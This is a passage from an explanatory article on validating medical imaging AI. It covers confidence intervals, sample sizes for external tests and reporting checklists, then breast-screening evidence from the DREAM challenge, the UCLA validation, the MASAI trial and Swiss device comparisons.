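In *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development*, Reinke, Li and colleagues (2025) found in experiments on surgical videos that ignoring this kind of grouping can understate uncertainty and even change which algorithm ranks first. One remedy is to resample whole patients. Researchers draw patients at random with replacement, keep all of each patient's images, recalculate the result and repeat many times. This requires patient identifiers, which many public collections lack. In the Parkinson's review,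 46 of the 264 studies gave only the number of images, recordings or signals, so readers couldn't tell how many people had taken part.

### Comparing internal and external results

When internal and external patients are different people, the 95% interval for the difference between two proportions is approximately

p₁ − p₂ ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂).

The hypothetical retinopathy network's performance falls from 93% to 83%. With 200 patients at each site, the confidence interval for this 10-point drop runs from 4 to 16 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

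Suppose the clinic's 93% accuracy came from correctly classifying 36 of 40 diseased patients and 150 of 160 healthy ones, while the hospital's figures were 30 of 40 and 136 of 160. Sensitivity fell by 15 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a 1-point gain to a 31-point loss. Specificity fell by 9 points, with an interval from a 2-point loss to a 15-point loss. The change in sensitivity is less certain because each site had only 40 diseased patients, compared with 160 healthy ones.

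Checking whether the two sites' separate intervals overlap is not a reliable substitute for calculating an interval for the difference. In this example, the Wilson intervals for specificity overlap slightly (0.89 to 0.97 and 0.79 to 0.90), but the interval for the difference excludes zero.

A difference that might be due to chance doesn't show that performance held up. *Coupled or Independent?* (2026), a study of systems that examine skin lesions, calls the similarity of two of its estimates "descriptive, not a test of equality". To show that sensitivity held up, researchers would have to decide beforehand how large a loss they would accept, then check that the confidence interval for the change in sensitivity excludes any larger loss. With a limit of 5 percentage points and a sensitivity of 90% at both sites, this takes about 280 diseased patients at each site, even if the measured difference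 is zero.

If class balance differs between sites, researchers should compare sensitivity and specificity separately or give both sites the same class balance. *Coupled or Independent?* used the same balance at both sites because its class ratio was originally 163 to 181 internally and 218 to 91 externally.

Comparing two networks on the same patients requires a different method, because only the images on which they disagree can show which is more accurate. A one-point advantage in accuracy on 500 images is a difference of five images. If one network alone is right on 25 images and the other alone on 20, chance could easily explain the difference, since 45 coin tosses would often split at least that unevenly. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 126 classification papers from a leading 2023 conference. The median test set, among papers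 that had one, contained 500 images. The median advantage over the next-best method was one point of accuracy, and only 13% of the papers included a significance test. Christodoulou and colleagues estimate that showing a one-point advantage takes at least eight times as many images as the median test set contained.

### How many patients an external test needs

Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommended at least 100 patients with the outcome being predicted, ideally 200 or more. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, considered such rules only a starting point, because precision also depends on how the model's probabilities are distributed.

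A single study of 100 patients could make a well-calibrated model look badly calibrated. In a simulation of 100 studies of that size, all testing a perfectly calibrated model, the estimated true risk for patients with a predicted risk below 5% ranged from about 0 to 30% across the studies. At a predicted risk of 90%, it ranged from about 60% to 100%.

Riley and colleagues instead choose how precise each measure should be, calculate how many patients each one needs, and use the largest number. Their example model predicts whether patients in hospital with COVID-19 will deteriorate, with an expected AUC of 0.77 and deterioration in 43% of patients. The model uses clinical data, but the method also applies to machine-learning models.

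| Measure | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| AUC, interval 0.1 wide | 347 |
| Benefit of treating at a risk of 30% | 407 |
| Ratio of observed to expected cases | 423 |
| Calibration slope, interval 0.3 wide | 949 |

The calibration slope shows whether predictions are too extreme or too cautious. Estimating it requires 949 patients, 408 of whom deteriorate, which is far more than under the rule of 100. Narrowing its interval to a width of 0.2 would require 2,137 patients. These calculations assume values for the AUC and prevalence at the new site. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) also allows for uncertainty in those values, which raises the requirement in its example from 1,056 patients to 1,181.

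The four measures don't include sensitivity or specificity at a fixed threshold. For these, a simple calculation gives a rough minimum:

diseased patients needed = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / margin².

Measuring a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 points takes 139 diseased patients. A hospital where 10% of patients have the disease would need a cohort of about 1,390, and a screening clinic where 1% do would need about 13,900.

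Imaging researchers often have to use an existing dataset of fixed size. Riley and colleagues advise calculating the expected width of the confidence intervals before obtaining the data, which can show that a test isn't worth running. Such planning seems rare, since only 5% of the studies in RAISE mentioned a power analysis, the usual calculation of how many patients a study needs.

### What a report has to contain

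Readers can repeat most of these checks themselves if researchers publish a few basic figures.

| Figures | Use |
|---|---|
| Patients and images in each class | Finding the majority-class baseline and the intervals for sensitivity and specificity |
| Age, sex and severity in each class | Spotting gaps such as the 32 years between the average healthy person and the average patient in OASIS |
| Confusion matrix at a threshold fixed in advance | Recalculating accuracy and PPV for another prevalence |
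| Calibration plot | Seeing whether a predicted risk of 30% means 30% at the new site |
| Sensitivity and specificity by subgroup, with counts | Separating worse recognition from a different mix of patients |

Researchers need to report demographic figures separately for each class, because an average age for the whole cohort would hide an age gap between classes. They should also state whether "validation" means tuning or testing, since Kim, Jang and colleagues found that studies of diagnostic algorithms use the word for both.

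TRIPOD+AI is a reporting checklist for prediction models, and CLAIM, updated in 2024, is one for AI in medical imaging. A paper can follow either checklist closely and still describe a flawed test, such as one that split scans by slice. PROBAST+AI helps reviewers judge whether flaws in a study could have biased its results.

There is little evidence on how well researchers follow the checklists. In the fetal ultrasound review, the median study met 64% of TRIPOD+AI and 71% of CLAIM. Only 24% of the studies reported any measure of calibration, and 14% compared results between groups of mothers. A study can therefore satisfy most of a checklist and still leave out figures that a hospital needs.

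Pinto Neto and Pinho rated 259 of the 264 Parkinson's studies (98%) at high risk of bias, using an adapted version of PROBAST, the predecessor of PROBAST+AI. Their version counts the lack of an external test as a source of bias. Without that item, 215 studies (81%) were still at high risk, most often because the sample was too small for the model. PROBAST+AI puts external evaluation in a separate part, which seems better because a model that hasn't been tested externally isn't necessarily bad.

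Missing information also limited the review. In 161 of the studies (61%), researchers didn't state how doctors had diagnosed Parkinson's disease. Pinto Neto and Pinho suspected that unequal class sizes had inflated some of the accuracies, but they hadn't extracted the test sets' class counts and judged that they couldn't reliably recover those counts from the published reports.

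## Breast screening: from external validation to a randomised trial

Even a fully reported external test measures only how a classifier scores images that doctors have already assessed. It can't show whether patients are better off when doctors use the classifier. In breast screening, researchers have moved from external tests to a randomised trial.

### One classifier in three screening programmes

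*Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms* (Schaffter, Buist and colleagues, 2020) describes the Digital Mammography DREAM Challenge, an international competition in 2016 and 2017 to build software that reads screening mammograms (breast X-rays). Kaiser Permanente Washington, an American healthcare provider, supplied 144,231 examinations of 85,580 women. Teams wrote programs to estimate whether a woman would be diagnosed with breast cancer within 12 months. The programs ran on a protected server, so no team could see the Kaiser images. The organisers then combined the best entries into an ensemble, a weighted combination of their scores, and tested it on held-out Kaiser examinations and on a Swedish collection from the Karolinska Institute.

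Hsu, Hippe and colleagues (2022), in *External Validation of an Ensemble Model for Automated Mammography Interpretation*, later ran the ensemble unchanged on mammograms from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). They analysed 37,317 examinations, chosen to include extra cancers and false alarms, and weighted the results to represent all 121,753 in the cohort.

| | Kaiser, held out | Karolinska | UCLA |
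|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 43,257 | 166,578 | 121,753 |
| Cancers per 1,000 examinations | 6.5 | 4.7 | 5.9 |
| Mean age | 58.4 | 53.3 | 58.9 |
| Ensemble, AUC | 0.895 | 0.923 | 0.852 |
| Radiologist, sensitivity | 85.9% | 77.1% | 82.6% |
| Radiologist, specificity | 90.5% | 96.7% | 93.0% |
| Ensemble, specificity at the radiologist's sensitivity | 76.1% | 92.5% | 69.7% |
| Ensemble combined with radiologist, AUC | 0.942 | 0.942 | 0.935 |

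Hsu and colleagues note that cancer was more common in Los Angeles, at 1.7% of women compared with 1.1% in each of the other two cohorts. But the Los Angeles women had about 2.9 examinations each and the Kaiser women 1.7, so class balance per examination was nearly the same in these two cohorts. A difference in class balance could not have lowered the AUC anyway.

The AUC rose in the first external test, in Sweden. Schaffter and colleagues think Swedish cancers may be easier to detect because women there wait longer between screenings. From that test alone, one would have expected the ensemble to do well in Los Angeles too.

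The ensemble, set to match the radiologists' sensitivity, would find about five cancers and raise about 300 false alarms per 1,000 examinations in Los Angeles. The radiologists found the same number of cancers with 69 false alarms. Hsu and colleagues summarise the ensemble's performance as a sensitivity of 54.7% and a specificity of 69.7%, but these figures come from two different thresholds. At the threshold that gives 54.7% sensitivity, specificity is 93.0%, so the ensemble is better than those two figures together imply, though still clearly worse than the radiologists.

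### Which women the ensemble did worse for

The Kaiser and Karolinska cohorts were mostly White. In Los Angeles, among examinations with race or ethnicity recorded, 58% were of White women, 11% of Hispanic women, 10% of Asian women and 9% of Black women. There is little evidence that this difference explains the lower AUC. The main subgroup results are for the combined score, which includes the radiologist's decision, and its AUC was similar across racial and ethnic groups. The combined score's specificity for Hispanic women was 89.4%, compared with 92.6% for the radiologists alone.

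The largest gap was among women who had already had breast cancer, who made up about 6% of examinations. For them, the combined score had 60% sensitivity and 80% specificity, compared with 85% and 94.5% for the radiologists. Hsu and colleagues point out that surgical scars can look like cancer, and that the public datasets used to develop most of the entries usually left out such women.

The classifier's sensitivity also fell in dense breast tissue, from 85% to 68%, but the radiologists' sensitivity fell by the same amount. Dense tissue makes tumours harder for both to detect, so the drop isn't evidence that the classifier failed to transfer.

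Combining the ensemble with the radiologist's decision kept the AUC high at all three sites, but this mostly reflects the radiologists' accuracy. At Kaiser, the combination raised specificity from 90.5% to 92.0% at the same sensitivity. Schaffter and colleagues calculated that a gain of this size could spare more than half a million American women a year from unnecessary further tests. In Los Angeles there was no gain, as specificity was 92.5% for the combination and 93.0% for the radiologists alone.

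### What a test on old mammograms leaves out

No radiologist in these studies saw the ensemble's scores. A formula combined the scores with decisions that radiologists had made years earlier. Radiologists who saw the scores might ignore a correct warning or accept a wrong one. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how doctors perform with AI support, cites experiments in which readers became much less accurate when the software gave wrong advice or missed a cancer. Sánchez treats this evidence as tentative because the studies were small or had weak designs.

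The diagnoses in old records also depend on what radiologists did at the time. A woman normally has a biopsy only if a radiologist recalls her for further tests. Suppose the ensemble flagged a tiny cancer that the radiologist overlooked, and the woman discovered it 18 months later. Under the 12-month rule in Los Angeles, the ensemble's flag would count as a false alarm and the radiologist's decision to clear her would count as correct. This biases the comparison in the radiologists' favour by an unknown amount.

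Waiting longer for diagnoses reduces the problem but changes what sensitivity measures. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested Google's software on 115,973 British mammograms with 39 months of follow-up. The first radiologist's sensitivity was 43.7%, and the software's was 54.1%. Much of the difference from the 82.6% in Los Angeles probably comes from the longer follow-up, which adds cancers that were invisible or didn't yet exist at screening.

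A retrospective result also applies only to the software version tested. In Norway, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 of one product. The newer version improved only on cancers that radiologists were already finding at screening, giving its highest score to 93.5% of them, compared with 87.1% for the older version. For cancers that appeared between screenings, there was no difference (44.5% and 45.0%).

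### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) avoided several of these problems by comparing two ways of running a screening programme. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* that, between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists.

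In the AI group, the commercial program Transpara (version 1.7) scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 or more they could also switch on marks around suspicious areas after their own first look. For roughly the top 1% of scores, they were told to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group to read.

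The table adds the final follow-up results from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues' *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026) and the interval cancer counts from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). An interval cancer is one that screening didn't detect and a doctor diagnoses before the next screening or within two years.

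| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms among those recalled | 772 | 765 |
| PPV of a recall | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
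| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) with almost the same number of false alarms. Most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. AI-supported screening found fewer invasive lobular cancers, which can be faint on a mammogram (31, compared with 40 in the other group), though chance could explain that difference.

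The number of readings fell by 44%, mainly because the trial's design assigned one radiologist instead of two to more than nine tenths of the examinations. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), a systematic review, therefore treats the saving as a programme's choice, not a property of the software. The important result is that detection didn't fall even though most examinations had only one reader.

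Radiologists often overruled the software. They were instructed to recall the examinations with the highest scores unless the alarm was obviously false, but they recalled only 38.9% of the 655. Recalling all of them would have added about 400 recalls and probably many more false alarms. A test of the software alone could not have predicted how often radiologists would overrule it.

The radiologists' behaviour may also have changed during the trial. Among the first 80,000 women, the AI group had 20% more detected cancers than the other group. Among the rest, the difference was about 60%, calculated from the published rates. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists learned to use the software and came to trust it more. The later group is small enough that chance could explain the increase instead.

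### Did the trial reduce missed cancers?

Interval cancers were the trial's main outcome, because they include cancers that the radiologists missed and tend to be more aggressive. The AI group had 12% fewer, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of less than 20%, so the trial met its goal, but it didn't establish a reduction. ecancer's report, which comes from the *Lancet*, overstates the result by saying that AI support "reduces" these diagnoses by 12%, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* also overstates it by presenting the fall as a finding.

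The higher sensitivity needs care too. The trial calculated it as

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers).

Sensitivity in the AI group was 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%, compared with 73.8% in the other group. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 338 / 431 = 78.4%. More than two thirds of the improvement therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, and would remain even if this had not prevented any interval cancers.

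Altogether, the AI group had 420 cancers and the other group had 355. Random assignment should have made the true numbers similar, so most of the 65 additional cancers are probably either ones that would have appeared after the two years or ones that would never have caused harm. Finding the first kind early may save lives, but finding the second kind is overdiagnosis, which leads to unnecessary treatment. Encouragingly, each group had only three cases of low-grade ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous, while the AI group had 12 more high-grade cases. The next screening round would be a better test, because the AI group should have fewer cancers left to find if the software mostly brought diagnoses forward.

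Sánchez notes that none of the trial's three analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis. MASAI still came much closer to measuring clinical benefit than the Los Angeles study did. Only the trial could show that, among comparable women, Swedish radiologists using this software found more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it. It also showed that removing most second readings didn't raise interval cancers by more than the agreed limit, which old records couldn't show because two radiologists had already read every examination in them.

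Large studies without randomisation also found higher cancer detection with AI support. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 when Denmark introduced AI support, and that in a German study of 463,094 women it was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI support and 5.7 without. These results make it less likely that MASAI's result was due to chance, but the women or the years compared may have differed in other ways.

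### Why Sweden doesn't settle the matter for other countries

Randomisation made the two groups in MASAI comparable, but Swedish women, radiologists and machines may still differ from those elsewhere. The trial used one AI product and one model of mammography machine, made by GE. Its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. The researchers had no data on race or ethnicity, although official statistics classed up to 35% of the target population as having an immigrant background.

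The Swedish radiologists also recalled only about 2% of women. Schaffter and colleagues put the rate at 9% to 10% in the United States, where a single radiologist usually reads each mammogram. An American clinic would therefore be replacing a different standard of care, and with no second reading to remove, it could not expect the same saving in workload.

Hernström and colleagues cite a study of 55,581 women in Sweden and a smaller one in Hungary, in which one radiologist using AI found only 4% to 5% more cancers than two radiologists did. They think the software and the way radiologists used it may explain the difference from MASAI, which was also carried out in Sweden. In the systematic review, recalls fell by 20% in the Danish programme and rose by 13% in a Spanish one. The review attributes this to where each programme sets its threshold and how it resolves disagreements.

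### No model is validated once and for all

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that a favourable external test never justifies calling a model "validated", because patients and measurements differ between places and both change over time.

Researchers tested another group's model for predicting deaths from COVID-19 in 24 cohorts from 16 countries. The average AUC was 0.77, but the 95% prediction interval, which estimates the range to expect in a new cohort, ran from 0.63 to 0.87. A hospital considering the model would learn little from the average alone. Patient mix can also lower the AUC, as in the dementia cohorts. In a test of 104 models for heart disease, the median AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.64, and about a third of that fall occurred because the new patients were more alike.

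An X-ray study illustrates the second reason. A network detected hip fractures with an AUC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in age, sex, pain and other traits, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner and details such as how urgently the doctor had ordered the X-ray, it fell to 0.52. The network had relied heavily on the circumstances of the X-ray, which differ between hospitals.

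Hospitals that watch only a model's AUC can miss changes over time. In a study of British and Irish heart operations from 2001 to 2011, EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, early on predicted a death rate of 5.6% when the actual rate was 4.1%. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, while the actual rate had fallen to 2.8%. Its AUC did not steadily decline over that period.

Van Calster and colleagues recommend testing a model locally before using it, then monitoring it and updating it when needed. They also question some journals' requirement that every paper presenting a new model include an external validation, because it encourages researchers to publish one favourable result from one place. They accept that good results from dozens of varied locations would be reassuring, but they object to treating validity as a permanent property of the model.

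### Testing locally with few cancers

Local testing can catch differences in how well an AI system performs on different mammography machines. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran one commercial system on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme that used three kinds of machine. They first applied one threshold to all the images, then chose the best threshold for each kind of machine.

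| | Siemens | Philips | GE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 11,773 | 5,764 | 5,136 |
| Cancers, including interval cancers | 74 | 35 | 21 |
| Flagged, common threshold | 23.5% | 5.0% | 22.7% |
| Sensitivity, common threshold | 90.5% | 65.7% | 90.5% |
| Flagged, own threshold | 12.9% | 8.4% | 17.2% |
| Sensitivity, own threshold | 87.8% | 77.1% | 90.5% |

The women screened on the three machines were similar in age, and scores on the Philips images remained about 10 points lower (on a scale of 0 to 100) after adjustment for age, breast density and other factors. With a lower threshold, the software detected some of the cancers it had missed. Blum and colleagues still judge performance on the Philips machine poor and suggest that a programme might have to stop using the software on that machine.

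Regulatory approval gave little protection against this. The software carries the CE mark, which shows that a manufacturer has declared its product to meet European requirements, but a clinic with a Philips machine could not have learned from the mark which machines produced the training images. The company has published no detailed account of those images. One of its executives told the researchers that most came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, which would explain the result.

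One argument against repeating such tests everywhere is the cost of retrieving old images, running the software and linking the results to a cancer registry. Another is the number of mammograms needed. At the Swiss rate of 5.7 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, even the old rule of thumb of 100 cases requires about 17,500 mammograms. A clinic that performs 5,000 a year would need three and a half years, plus time for interval cancers to appear, and by then the supplier may have replaced the software.

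A clinic that doesn't wait for more cancers could reject good software or keep bad software by chance. If the software flags 25 of the 29 cancers in a year, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 69% to 95%. Adjusting the threshold to so few cancers is riskier still, as in the Bangladeshi X-ray experiment. The Swiss thresholds have this weakness too, since the one for GE machines was set using 21 cancers and Blum and colleagues measured its performance on the same women.

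This is a strong argument against every clinic choosing its own threshold from its own cancers, but not against local checks in general, because some of the most useful checks need no diagnoses. A few hundred mammograms are enough to distinguish a machine on which the software flags 5% of women from one on which it flags 23%. The difference doesn't show which rate is right and could reflect different patients, but it is reason enough to investigate before anyone relies on the scores. In the British study of Google's software, researchers ran a similar check after the retrospective test. They used the software at 12 sites on 9,266 current cases without letting it affect care, and found that the scores had shifted enough to require new thresholds.

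Sensitivity is better measured across a whole programme, where clinics can pool their cancer cases and report results separately for each machine and software version. Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, has called for continuous monitoring of this kind, according to ecancer. Many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI-supported screening. Lång told Lund University that getting started is "a rather low bar", since it mainly means connecting the software to existing systems. Given the Swiss evidence, a programme should also compare scores across its machines before radiologists start using them.
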